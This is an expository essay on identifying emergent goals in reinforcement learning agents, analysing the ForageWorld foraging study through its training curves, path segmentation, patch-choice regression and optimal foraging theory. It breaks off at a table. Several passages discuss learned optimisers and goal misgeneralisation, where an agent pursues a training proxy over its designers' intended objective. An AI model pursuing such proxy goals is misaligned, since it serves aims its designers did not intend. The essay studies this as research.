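# Emergent goals in open-ended reinforcement learning, and how to identify them from behaviour and neural data

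## What it means for a trained agent to have a goal nobody specified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. A designer usually writes the reward function, the rule that sets this number. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of a chess program, whose reward function can be as simple as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over an episode, such as one game or one life in a simulated world.

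An emergent goal is an outcome that an agent reliably works towards although neither the reward function nor an instruction names it. Amir and colleagues point out that a learner's preferences need not match the ones its reward implies, so such goals are possible. They also cite theoretical work that casts doubt on a separate assumption of standard theory, that any goal amounts to maximising some suitably designed reward.

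### From reward to behaviour

The learned mapping from what the agent has observed to its next action is its policy, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. An agent that sees only a small part of its world also needs memory. A recurrent network supplies this with a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it carries from one step to the next. If $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $h_t$ the hidden state, then

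$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid h_t),$$

so the network updates its state from the old state and the new observation, and the policy $\pi$ then gives the probabilities from which it draws the action $a_t$. Training sets the weights inside $f$ and $\pi$. If the weights stay fixed afterwards, whatever the agent retains about this particular episode, such as where it last found food, has to sit in $h_t$. Researchers who borrow methods from neuroscience treat recordings of $h_t$ as the agent's neural data.

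A model-free agent has no explicit component that predicts how the world will respond to its actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way of training such agents, lets the agent act for a while, compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted, and slightly adjusts the weights so that actions with better-than-predicted results become more likely in similar situations. The reward affects the agent only through these adjustments, and nothing in the procedure encodes the reward function in the network as a goal.

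Alignment theory, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, then took up this question. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that in model-free methods such as PPO, reward shapes the agent's computations but need not become what the agent pursues.

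In a simple game the distinction hardly matters. A high score at Pong shows that the agent can return the ball, because there is no other way to score well. Open-ended environments are large, varied worlds, often newly generated for each episode, in which many strategies can succeed. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much-used example, a two-dimensional survival game designed so that no single strategy works everywhere. The player explores nine generated floors of caves and dungeons, eating, drinking, sleeping, crafting tools and fighting 19 kinds of creature. Potions change their effects at random between episodes, so an agent has to learn each effect by trial and remember it. The agent is rewarded the first time it reaches each of 65 achievements in an episode. It also loses a little reward when it takes damage and regains a little when it recovers.

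Agents in an early version of Craftax learned to avoid dungeons, although the reward function did not specify this. Every achievement in that version was worth one point, and agents that entered the dungeons usually died soon afterwards. Matthews and colleagues wanted agents to explore, so they raised the reward for harder achievements to 3, 5 or 8 points.

### Three things that go by the name of emergent goal

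Avoiding dungeons is a subgoal that the reward makes useful without naming it. Most goals of this sort are unsurprising once someone has spotted them. For example, an agent whose target is behind a locked door needs to fetch the key. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model this task on a small grid, and it collected the key in every run. ForageWorld, a foraging task built on Craftax, rewards an agent for staying fed, watered, rested and healthy, and returning to food patches there appears to be another such subgoal.

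A proxy is something that coincides with the reward throughout training but can diverge from it later. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so no amount of further training in those mazes favours one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Experimenters have since produced such failures, called goal misgeneralisation, in real agents. Turner argues more generally that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it.

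An agent can also have dispositions that no reward favours. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door from their grid but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards it. But the model may have learned from its training text that keys usually open something, in which case its tendency to go for the key is a proxy carried over from earlier training. Behaviour on the grid cannot settle whether this is so. Sorting an emergent goal into one of these three categories therefore requires some knowledge of what the agent trained on.

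Distinguishing the three matters because each raises a different concern. A subgoal should fade when it stops being useful, provided the agent can tell that it has. An agent will keep pursuing a proxy even when doing so lowers its reward. A disposition that nothing favours may reduce reward so little during training that its effect isn't visible in the reward curve.

### What a claim about goals commits one to

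"The agent is trying to get back to the food" can be a modest claim or a bold one. The modest claim is that we can predict what the agent does by treating it as if it had this goal. Daniel Dennett gave the classic defence of this reading, which he called the intentional stance. In the strategy described in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), an observer treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett counts any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions as a believer in the full sense.

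Dennett avoids attributing goals to everything by asking whether the intentional stance adds predictive power. It adds none for a lectern, which behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, because everyone already knew it would stay put and made up the desire to fit. Attributing to a chess computer a wish to keep its rook does help, because it narrows down the computer's next move when hardly any other practical method would. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but Dennett insists that its success or failure is an objective fact.

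*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) disagrees with Dennett and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that makes its way through a grid to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Its path fits all of these, and doesn't show whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. The paper concludes that a goal-directedness score measures how well some formal model fits the system, an objection that also applies to the formal measures researchers have proposed. The disagreement with Dennett is narrower than it sounds, though. He grants that two rival interpretations may work about equally well, but holds that how well each one works is a matter of fact. This is useful for studying an agent in a simulator, where researchers can swap the cheese and rerun the grid a thousand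 times to test each interpretation.

Swapping the cheese tests the stronger claim that the agent would keep working towards the outcome if circumstances changed. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a similar idea in its survey of philosophical theories of belief and desire, which starts with those that require the least internal structure. On the dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, across actual and merely possible situations. The paper groups this theory with Dennett's, since neither requires any particular internal machinery, and notes that on some versions even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs. In philosophical terms, then, persistence is much the same kind of claim as the modest one, with more tests behind it. Those tests matter in the laboratory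 because, in the mazes with red doors, both descriptions of the agent predict its behaviour perfectly until somebody paints a door blue.

The strongest reading is that something inside the agent represents the goal and that this representation drives its actions. Representationalist theories of mind, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, treat beliefs and desires as internal representations of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues set a stricter condition, calling a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. One can always describe the cap's behaviour as meeting some objective, such as "behave like a bottle cap", but that description adds no information.

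Behaviour alone can be enough to attribute a goal to an agent when the aim is to predict where it will be in a hundred steps, in an arena like those it was trained in. Requiring an internal representation of the goal would also rule out much of what biologists reasonably believe about animals' goals. Predicting what the agent will do in a world unlike its training gives better reason to examine the mechanism. Arghal and colleagues give two more reasons to examine it. An agent may seem to lack a goal when it only lacks the ability to achieve it, and it may behave well because doing so happens to serve some other goal.

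The bold claim is hard to establish, however, and finding information about food in the hidden state is not enough. Dennett holds that an inner feature can be a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour. That seems right for these agents, and if it is, a researcher has to show that the policy uses the information. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. An agent could remember a patch's location and use it to steer without any internal search.

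### An agent walks towards a food patch

Suppose an agent in a large grid world sees only a small window around itself. Some hundreds of steps ago it ate at a food patch, then wandered off to explore. Now its hunger is rising, and it walks more or less straight back to the patch. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a post about their ForageWorld research, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) use nearly this case to explain why planning is very difficult to recognise from behaviour alone. The agent's return to the patch has at least four possible explanations.

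The agent may be following a route it planned by forming possible sequences of moves, evaluating them and choosing one. It may instead remember the direction to the patch, update it as it moves, and reduce the distance at each step. It may be repeating a fixed habit, a sequence of moves that some cue triggers because such sequences were rewarded in training. In a newly generated arena, the weights cannot contain a route to this particular patch, so the habit would have to be general, such as turning round after a long outward leg. Or the agent may only be reacting to food in view.

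| Explanations to separate | Kind of evidence | What would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Planned route or remembered direction | Altered environment; intervention on the hidden state | With a known dead end on the straight line, a planner turns off early and a direction-follower turns at the wall. Changing a later leg of a stored route redirects only the planner. |
| Planned route or fixed habit | Altered environment | If the return begins from a different spot that the agent has walked to, a planner takes a new path to the same patch. A habit repeats the old moves and ends elsewhere. |
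| Planned route or food in view | Recorded behaviour | A planner sets off while the patch is still outside the window. |
| Remembered direction or fixed habit | Altered environment | After an obstacle forces a sidestep, a direction-follower aims at the patch again. A habit carries on and misses. |
| Remembered direction or food in view | Recorded behaviour | A direction-follower holds its heading with no food visible. |
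| Fixed habit or food in view | Altered environment | If the visible food moves a few squares, a reacting agent follows it. A habit runs to the old place. |

Psychologists have long studied the difference between habits and goal-directed actions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* distinguishes the two in the common way, by whether the animal has a representation of the goal in memory when it acts. The standard test is to train an animal to work for food, then pair that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. *Investigating habits* recounts an early experiment in which animals with only moderate training then worked less, even though the test session provided no food they could have learned from. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the same procedure for rats in mazes, where a rat that keeps running to the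 food paired with illness is judged to be acting out of habit.

One could fill an artificial agent's hunger gauge and watch whether it still heads for the patch. But hunger is one of the agent's inputs and may itself be the cue that triggers the habit, so an agent that stops when full may still be acting from habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns of the opposite error, in which goal-directed actions look like habits because the experimenter has not really devalued the outcome.

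A planned route and a remembered direction are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both involve a stored trace of where the patch is, so either could satisfy the bold claim about goals, and they produce the same path on open ground. Even the dead end in the table doesn't settle which one an agent is using, because the agent could have learned a general skill of skirting walls it remembers. Decoding the agent's future positions from its hidden state gives only limited evidence of planning, because an agent that steadily follows a heading has a predictable future position even if it has worked out nothing beyond its next step.

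## What training curves show and hide: the ForageWorld experiment

The first evidence about a trained agent is usually its training curve, a plot of average reward or another summary score against the amount of training. The curve shows whether the agent improved and how quickly. Comparing it with detailed records of what the agents did helps us judge how much more we can learn from it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues collected both for a study presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, plotted training curves for several variants of the agent, and then analysed how the agents moved and what their hidden states contained.

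### A world where food runs out

ForageWorld is a grid of 96 × 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, about 1 per cent of the arena. It also receives its health, food, drink and energy levels and a list of what it is carrying. It eats cows, which appear at fixed spawning points and drift outwards. A food patch runs low as the agent eats there and refills slowly, but lakes never run dry. Predators sometimes appear near food patches and chase the agent when they have a clear line of sight. More of them appear at night.

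The agent gets hungry, thirsty and tired over time. Only sleep restores energy, and the agent can't move while it sleeps. It can fall asleep only once its energy is below half. Starvation and extreme thirst reduce its health, and it dies when health reaches zero. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 100,000 steps, a limit that even very competent agents rarely reach. The agent starts the next episode in the centre of a newly generated arena, with food, water and obstacles in different places.

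Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced Craftax's rewards for achievements with a reward for staying in good condition:

$$R = 0.1 \times \bigl(1 + \operatorname{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\bigr)$$

Each sign is +1 when the level is above 5, −1 when it is below and 0 when it is exactly 5. If $k$ of the four levels are below 5 and the rest are above, the formula reduces to $R = 0.5 - 0.2k$. The reward per step is therefore 0.5 with all four levels above 5, 0.3 with one below, 0.1 with two below, −0.1 with three below and −0.3 with all four below.

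The paper's prose describes a different rule, under which the reward is positive only when all four levels are above the threshold. The two rules differ most clearly during sleep. The agent can sleep only after its energy drops below half, so under the prose rule it would get no positive reward for at least the first part of every sleep. Under the formula, it would earn 0.3 a step during that time, as long as it was fed, watered and healthy. Only the training code would show which rule the agents learned from, though the formula is more exact. The same goals count as emergent under either rule.

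Both rules include food level in the reward, so an agent that looks for food is doing something very close to what its designers specified. Calling food-seeking an emergent goal would stretch the term, and the same goes for drinking and sleeping. But neither rule has a term for exploring the arena, choosing among food patches, returning to the starting point or making tools. Trained agents nonetheless make a sword for fighting predators and a pickaxe for clearing stone.

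Designers can intend a goal without including it in the reward. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tried limits of 48, 72 and 108 cows per arena and chose 108 because competent agents then balanced leaving patches with returning to them. They picked the largest of three map sizes because it required the most navigation and memory. So although the reward had no term for revisitation (returning to a food patch found earlier in the same episode), the designers tuned the world until it happened. Exploration was more plausibly a surprise. In a later post, they write that they did not expect the structured exploration they found, since nothing in the learning objective encouraged exploring beyond the need to survive.

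### The agent and its training

The standard agent was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the hidden state carries over to the next step. Its hidden state held 512 numbers, and the whole network had about 6.5 million weights. Training used PPO on 1,024 copies of the world at once, with an update after every 64 steps in each copy. Each iteration therefore covered 65,536 steps, and the full 3 billion steps took about 45,800 iterations. Each run lasted one to two days on a single graphics processor and took the agent through hundreds of thousands of episodes, which implies an average life of between 3,000 and 30,000 steps.

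Afterwards, Simmons-Edler and colleagues kept the saved versions of the network that scored best in arenas held back from training. They froze the weights for the behavioural analysis, so the agents' only memory of a test arena was their hidden state.

Training objectives other than reward also shaped the network. PPO's objective included a small entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to vary its individual moves but gives no credit for reaching a new part of the arena. The standard agent also had a position-prediction loss, which trained it to report where it was relative to its starting point. The designers therefore explicitly trained it to keep track of its starting point, but not to return there.

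The discount on future reward during training may help explain why agents explored. Training discounted reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent of its full value and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, so their next meal counted substantially in training, while a meal 2,000 steps later counted for almost nothing. Training is therefore unlikely to have reinforced early exploration for the knowledge it would provide much later in the episode. More probably, it reinforced trips into unknown territory because they led to food or water within a few hundred steps, and the agents gained knowledge of the arena as a by-product. This is an inference from the settings, and nobody has tested it by training agents with different discounts.

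### Comparing the curves

A single training curve shows little more than that the agent learned. Researchers can learn more by changing one part of the setup, retraining from scratch and comparing the curves, because a difference in score can then be attributed to that change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did this for memory, network size, pruning (here, deleting the weakest connections, about 90 per cent of the total), position prediction and field of view. Each plotted curve is the mean of five runs that differed only in their random seed.

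| Change to the agent | Effect on performance | Effect on recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, which has no memory, in place of the recurrent one | Much worse | Gets stuck in small loops and dies far sooner |
| 64 recurrent units in place of 512 | Worse | None described |
| 128 recurrent units, with pruning | Worse | None described |
| 512 recurrent units, with pruning | About the same | No substantial change |
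| No position-prediction loss | Worse in large arenas, about the same in small ones | Little change in movement |
| Forward-facing view only | Faster early learning; the final score gives no sign of the change in behaviour | Longer trips earlier in training, and denser local searching |

The firmest result from Simmons-Edler and colleagues is that success in ForageWorld requires memory. A feedforward network chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its action probabilities are the same whenever it returns to a place that looks the same. In a large arena with many similar-looking areas, this makes the agent likely to go in circles, as the recorded path of a memoryless agent shows. They regard planning as helpful but not necessary.

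These agents probably need their hidden state. The looping is what one would expect from a lack of memory, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that agents with memory had already done substantially better on Craftax than agents without it. However, removing the recurrent part also makes the network smaller, and the 64-unit agents show that size matters by itself. Testing a feedforward agent with as many weights as the standard one would separate the two effects.

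The training curve can't show what the agents need memory for. An agent could use its hidden state to recall a food patch from 800 steps ago, to hold a steady heading, or to keep running from a predator that has just left its view, and losing the hidden state would hurt it in every case. A memoryless agent also can't add up its own movements to track its position. Position tracking seems to be useful in large arenas, judging by the agents trained without the position-prediction loss, so part of the benefit of memory may come from tracking position rather than from remembering food.

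The last two rows of the table suggest that either score or visible behaviour can change without the other. Agents trained without the position-prediction loss scored worse in large arenas, although their movements looked much the same. Agents with a forward-facing view moved differently, but the difference did not show in their final scores. This second case is weaker than it first appears, because the detailed behavioural data on the forward-facing agents cover only the early and middle parts of training. By the time the final scores were taken, these agents may still have been behaving differently, or they may have converged on the standard agents' habits.

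### Different lives, same score

Why a score leaves so much open is easy to see from the reward formula. Let $\bar{k}$ be the average number of an agent's four levels that are below 5 over its life, counting a level of exactly 5 as half. An agent that lives for $T$ steps then collects a total of

$$T \times (0.5 - 0.2\,\bar{k}).$$

Where the agent went, which patches it used and why it left them affect this sum only through $T$ and $\bar{k}$.

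Three hypothetical agents can behave differently and still each collect a total reward of 2,300. The first remembers a dozen patches and walks a circuit between them. It lives for 5,000 steps and has one level below 5 for a fifth of them, so its $\bar{k}$ is 0.2 and its average reward is 0.46 a step. The second settles between a lake and a single food patch and waits for the cows to come back. It has no level below 5 for nine tenths of its life, but for the other tenth it is starving and has two levels below 5 at once. Its $\bar{k}$ is therefore also 0.2, and it also lives for 5,000 steps. The third wanders about and eats whatever it meets. It is often hungry, with a $\bar{k}$ of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.4 a step, but it is good at avoiding predators and lives for 5,750 steps.

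A curve of total reward would reach the same height for all three agents. Plotting reward per step or length of life would distinguish the wanderer but not the first two agents from each other, even though they would respond very differently to a change in the world. If cows came back half as fast, the agent that depends on one patch would struggle to find enough food, while the one with a dozen patches might just lengthen its circuit.

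A very high score narrows down the strategies an agent could be using, because fewer strategies can reach it. ForageWorld's agents fall far short of the maximum because competent agents usually die before the 100,000-step limit. This leaves room for many strategies that are good enough but fail in different ways.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) compared four agents on a foraging task in a simulated laboratory. One acted at random, one followed a heuristic, one was trained with PPO, and one was trained with Dreamer-v3, a method in which the agent builds a predictive model of its world and practises inside it. Over 100 test episodes, every pair of agents differed significantly in score except the Dreamer-v3 agent and the heuristic agent. This doesn't prove that the two were equally good, but their scores were close enough that someone who saw only the scores would have struggled to tell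 which agent had a model of the world and which followed a heuristic.

Agents trained in the same way can behave differently. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a practical problem because it makes results hard to replicate and faults hard to trace. It proposes training for both high reward and similar policies across independent runs of the same algorithm on the same task. It measures similarity by comparing the policies' action probabilities in the situations those policies reach. In ForageWorld, too, Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that only some runs produced agents that preferred patches where they were unsure of their position. An average over five runs may therefore combine several strategies.

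Plotting other summary scores doesn't remove the difficulty. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid h_t).$$

Entropy fell as training went on, which the ForageWorld researchers read as growing confidence in goal-directed choices. The agents did become more decided, but so would an agent settling into a rigid habit, so the fall doesn't favour goals over habits. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other questions that performance measures leave unanswered, including when an agent makes a long-term decision and in what circumstances its policy might fail. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent in a new setting would probably want to know both.

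### Sudden changes in the middle of training

Averaging and smoothing training curves can also hide how an agent learned its skills. Suppose each of five runs learns a new skill suddenly, and its reward per step jumps from 0.1 to 0.4. The first run jumps at iteration 12,000 and the others follow at intervals of 4,000. The mean of the five then climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 in five small steps spread over 16,000 iterations. A moving average over time, which the ForageWorld plots use, would make this look like steady, gradual learning, even though every run learned the skill suddenly.

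A careful reader might still notice the change in spread between runs. The standard deviation rises to about 0.15, half the size of the jump, while only some runs have jumped, and falls again once the last one has. But such a rise can have other causes, and plotting the five runs separately is a much simpler way to see whether they jumped at different times.

ForageWorld's agents seem to have changed suddenly. Early in training they followed what Simmons-Edler and colleagues call a "fishing" strategy, staying still near the starting point for long periods. This makes some sense under the reward formula, because an agent that does nothing earns reward for as long as its reserves last, and a drifting cow may come within reach. Then, at around 20,000 iterations, or about 1.3 billion steps, several measures of behaviour shifted together. The agents travelled further, both when exploring at the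 start of an episode and when returning to patches later. They traded off food against water more strategically and made tools much more often. Their defence against predators also began to improve, but gradually.

The reward curves showed these transitions only in part. To see them, the researchers needed several other measures, including distance from the starting point, how evenly the agent spread its time over the arena, how often predators were in view, and how many tools it made. This is the best evidence in the study that a reward curve can fail to show a change of strategy while it is under way. An agent that has just given up waiting and started to travel may find more food but also meet more predators, so its reward might rise only modestly at first, during the biggest change in its behaviour.

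We can be less certain about how sudden the shift was. Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged data once every 2,048 iterations, or 134 million steps, so an entire run has about 22 points. A change that took 100 million steps could fall between two neighbouring points and look instantaneous.

Pruning could also explain the change in behaviour, without the agents having discovered a better strategy. The baseline agent's settings schedule pruning at iteration 20,000, exactly when the behaviour shifted. The study used both pruned and unpruned agents, and its account of the staged learning doesn't specify which kind the plots show. If the plotted agents were pruned, they lost most of their connections around the time they supposedly discovered long-distance foraging. Pruning would also explain why separate runs changed together, if they did, because all of them would have been pruned on the same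 schedule. Runs that found a new strategy by chance would be more likely to find it at different times.

Pruning probably doesn't fully explain the start of long-range exploration. Deleting connections usually harms a network before it helps, and these agents improved. The researchers chose iteration 20,000, they say, because baseline agents had begun to perform reasonably by then, so they may simply have scheduled the pruning for a time when the agents were changing anyway. Agents with a forward-facing view also took up long-range exploration sooner than the standard ones, which would be hard to explain if exploration had to wait for pruning. But the coincidence is too close to ignore, and it would be easy to check. One could train a few agents with pruning moved to iteration 10,000 or 30,000, and a few with no pruning, and see whether the start of long-range exploration moves too.

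## Reading goals from recorded behaviour

A record of where an agent went and what it did there narrows down its possible goals much further than a score can. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put their trained agents in arenas the agents had never seen and logged each agent's position, four levels, actions and any nearby cows or predators at every step of its life. They then analysed the logs with methods biologists use to study animals.

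### Wide loops, then straight lines

In path analysis, the researcher plots the agent's position at each step, divides the path into stretches and describes them. Early in an episode, agents in ForageWorld walk a loop out from the starting point and back, then another in a new direction. The loops widen until they cover most of the arena. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the agents then mostly walk directly between food patches they already know. They still explore a little, which occasionally reveals a shortcut or a new patch, but they loop back to the starting point less often.

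These drawings suggest that the agents have two goals, learning the layout and getting back to known food. The evidence for the second is stronger. An agent in the middle of a 9 × 11 window sees at most five squares in any direction, so when it sets off on a direct walk of 30 squares, it can't be reacting to food in view. *ForageWorld*, an earlier conference poster (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025), credits the agents with internal maps for navigation and planning. A direct walk alone doesn't require a map, since remembering the direction to the patch would be enough.

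The published drawings come from a few episodes that the researchers considered representative. One could measure directness across all episodes by dividing the fewest moves needed to reach a patch by the number the agent made. An agent that takes 50 moves to reach a patch 40 moves away would score 0.8. Since no agent can remember a patch it has never visited, first visits provide a baseline, and clearly higher scores on later visits would be good evidence of memory.

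The returns to the starting point are harder to interpret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the agents may go back there to get their bearings, which would make sense for agents trained to report their position relative to that point. But the starting point is also the centre of a square arena, and an agent that keeps crossing the arena will often pass near the middle. The later returns may simply result from these crossings, although the early loops look more deliberate.

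Simmons-Edler and colleagues also compare the early loops with published tracks of ants and bees, which make similar widening loops in different directions. They call the similarity qualitative, and it extends only to shape. The ant was searching for its nest after an experimenter had moved it. The bee tracks show an insect's first three flights from its nest, so the loops widen over several trips. A ForageWorld agent has no nest, and its loops widen within a single life. If an ant searching for its nest and an agent without one make similar loops, the loops are weak evidence of either one's goal.

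### Sorting movement into types

Segmentation uses an algorithm to sort movements instead of relying, as drawings do, on what the researcher happens to notice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues took the agent's step size and turning angle over a moving window of seven steps, then used bayesmove, a software package for animal tracking data, to group the movements into short-range, mid-range and long-range states. The grouping used no information about food or predators, so any connection between these and the movement states is a finding rather than a product of how the states were defined.

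To look for such connections, the researchers fitted conditional inference trees to predict switches from one movement state to another. These trees repeatedly split the data on the variable most strongly associated with the outcome. The most useful predictors included the agent's food level, the error in its estimate of its own position, the presence of predators and the number of cows nearby. Short-range movement clustered around food and eating. Mid-range movement often coincided with predators, which the researchers read as a sign of evasion or scanning.

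This suggests the unsurprising goals of feeding, escaping and travelling. The analysis is mainly useful for checking that the agents' movements depend on hunger and danger rather than on a fixed timetable. It can't establish what an agent is trying to reach when it switches, because food level is one of the network's inputs, and a policy that walked further in any direction whenever food ran low would produce the same split in the tree. The labels also need care. Predators tend to appear near food patches, so mid-range movement may partly be the way agents move around patches. Competent agents also spend about a quarter of their time asleep, so some of the "short-range movement" may be rest, unless the researchers removed it.

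Simmons-Edler and colleagues give better evidence of evasion in another experiment, in which they trained agents that could not damage predators. These agents moved much like the standard agents and survived about as long, so killing predators can't contribute much to survival. It is therefore puzzling that the standard agents make swords. If a sword hardly helps, making one may be closer to a disposition that reward barely favours than to a useful subgoal. But the unarmed agents may have learned to dodge better, in which case swords could still be useful to agents that have them.

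### Which patch the agent goes back to

Neither method explains why an agent heads for one known patch and not another. For this, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a decision GLM, a logistic regression that predicts whether the agent chose a patch from that patch's history. They found each occasion on which an agent ate at a patch, went back 50 steps, and treated that moment as the decision. For a patch whose history variables are $x_1, \dots, x_7$, the model has the form

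$$P(\text{chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta_0 + \alpha_{\text{agent}} + \sum_{j=1}^{7} \beta_j x_j.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $\alpha_{\text{agent}}$ adjusts it for each agent, and the coefficients $\beta_j$ are the same for all five agents. A positive $\beta_j$ means that agents more often chose patches with a higher value of the corresponding variable, when the other variables were equal.

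| Patch history variable | Coefficient | Chance of choosing the patch if the variable is one standard deviation higher (starting from 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recency (time since the last visit) | −0.598 | 35% |
| Cows seen | +0.531 | 63% |
| Uncertainty (error in the agent's position estimate) | +0.095 | 52% |
| Predator encounters | −0.093 | 48% |
| Eating rate | −0.080 | 48% |
| Dwell time | −0.064 | 48% |
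| Drinking rate | +0.007 | 50% |

The right-hand column assumes that the researchers standardised the variables, so that one unit is one standard deviation. They probably did, since the standard errors are all between 0.025 and 0.032, about what standardised variables would give with this much data. If an agent has seen one standard deviation more cows than average at a patch, $z$ rises by 0.531 and the odds are multiplied by $e^{0.531} \approx 1.70$, so even odds become 1.7 to 1, or a 63 per cent chance. If the agent's last visit was also one standard deviation longer ago than average, $z$ changes by $0.531 - 0.598 = -0.067$, and the chance drops to 48 per cent because the long absence slightly more than cancels out the effect of the extra cows.

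The coefficient for "recency" is negative, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that agents prefer recently visited patches, so the variable must count the time since the last visit. Their figure caption also reports a mild preference for patches with longer dwell times, but the negative coefficient for dwell time would mean a preference for shorter ones. Either the caption has the direction wrong or the researchers coded this variable in reverse too. The discrepancy matters little because the effect is under two percentage points per standard deviation, and its p-value of 0.032 is weak evidence from a model that tests seven variables at once.

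The overall fit is modest. The published measure is the Cox–Snell pseudo-$R^2$, which compares the model's log-likelihood $\ell$ with that of a model without predictors, $\ell_0$:

$$R^2 = 1 - e^{2(\ell_0 - \ell)/n}.$$

With $\ell = -5019.4$, $n = 7978$ and a published value of 0.1201, $\ell_0$ is about −5,530, as it would be if almost exactly half the entries were chosen patches. The 7,978 entries, which the paper calls revisitation decisions, are more likely to be about 4,000 chosen patches and as many rejected ones. With evenly divided data this measure can't exceed 0.75, so a value of 0.12 doesn't mean that the model explains 12 per cent of choices. A more intuitive figure is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to what actually happened. This is 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

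The coefficients can be right even if the fit is weak. The agents sample their actions from a distribution, and their choices may also depend on hunger, the time of day or a predator on the way. But the model leaves out most of what determines where an agent goes next.

Distance to the patch is missing too, although the paper's text lists proximity among the factors behind revisits. This gap is serious because the chosen patch is, by definition, one that the agent reached within 50 steps, while a rejected patch may be on the far side of the arena. The agent is also more likely to have visited nearby patches recently. The largest coefficient in the table could therefore mostly reflect agents eating at patches close to them.

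The coefficient for cows has a related problem. A visit counts as a choice only if the agent eats. An agent that wandered at random and ate whenever it could would eat more often at patches that were nearby, well stocked and not yet eaten down. The regression would then show a preference for recent visits, many cows and little past eating, which matches the signs in the table. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude from the regression that the agents keep track of each patch's history and use it to choose, rather than simply wandering from patch to patch. I think the direct paths are good evidence against random wandering, and the regression adds little to them.

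Adding distance to the model and counting visits that end without a meal would be easy improvements. A stricter control would be to run the same regression on a simulated agent that always walks to the nearest known patch. If the trained agents showed a preference that the simulated agent didn't, that would be better evidence that they use what they remember about each patch.

The coefficient for uncertainty is small (+0.095), but it suggests the most interesting goal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues speculate that agents try to reduce some overall uncertainty by returning to patches where their position estimates were poor. Only some runs produced this preference, and the model uses the same coefficients for all five agents, so the value may be an average over agents with and without the preference. Fitting a separate regression to each agent would show which ones have it.

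Even a strong and consistent coefficient would not establish a motive. "Uncertainty" in this model is the gap between the agent's estimated and true positions. The agent never observes its true position, so at most it can choose patches by something that tends to accompany the gap, such as distance from the starting point, unfamiliar terrain or an internal signal of doubt. Only the last of these would fit a goal of reducing uncertainty. The coefficient for cows is also ambiguous, since it would fit an agent that remembers how many cows it saw, one that remembers only that it ate well, or one that prefers the kind of terrain where cows appear.

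### Comparing agents with an ideal forager

Another approach is to work out what an agent with a particular goal should do, and then check whether the trained agent does it. For foraging, biologists use the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. It applies to an animal that depletes patches of food as it eats and must spend time travelling between them. To gather food at the highest long-run rate, the animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

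If $G(T)$ is the food gathered in $T$ steps at a patch and $\tau$ is the travel time to the next, the long-run rate is

$$R(T) = \frac{G(T)}{T + \tau}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the rule for the best leaving time $T^*$:

$$G'(T^*) = \frac{G(T^*)}{T^* + \tau} = R(T^*).$$

Suppose a patch yields 30 units a step at first and the yield falls by about 1 per cent with each step, so that $G(T) = 3000\,(1 - e^{-T/100})$.

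| Steps in the patch | Food gathered | Average per step with 50 steps of travel | Average per step with 100 steps of travel |
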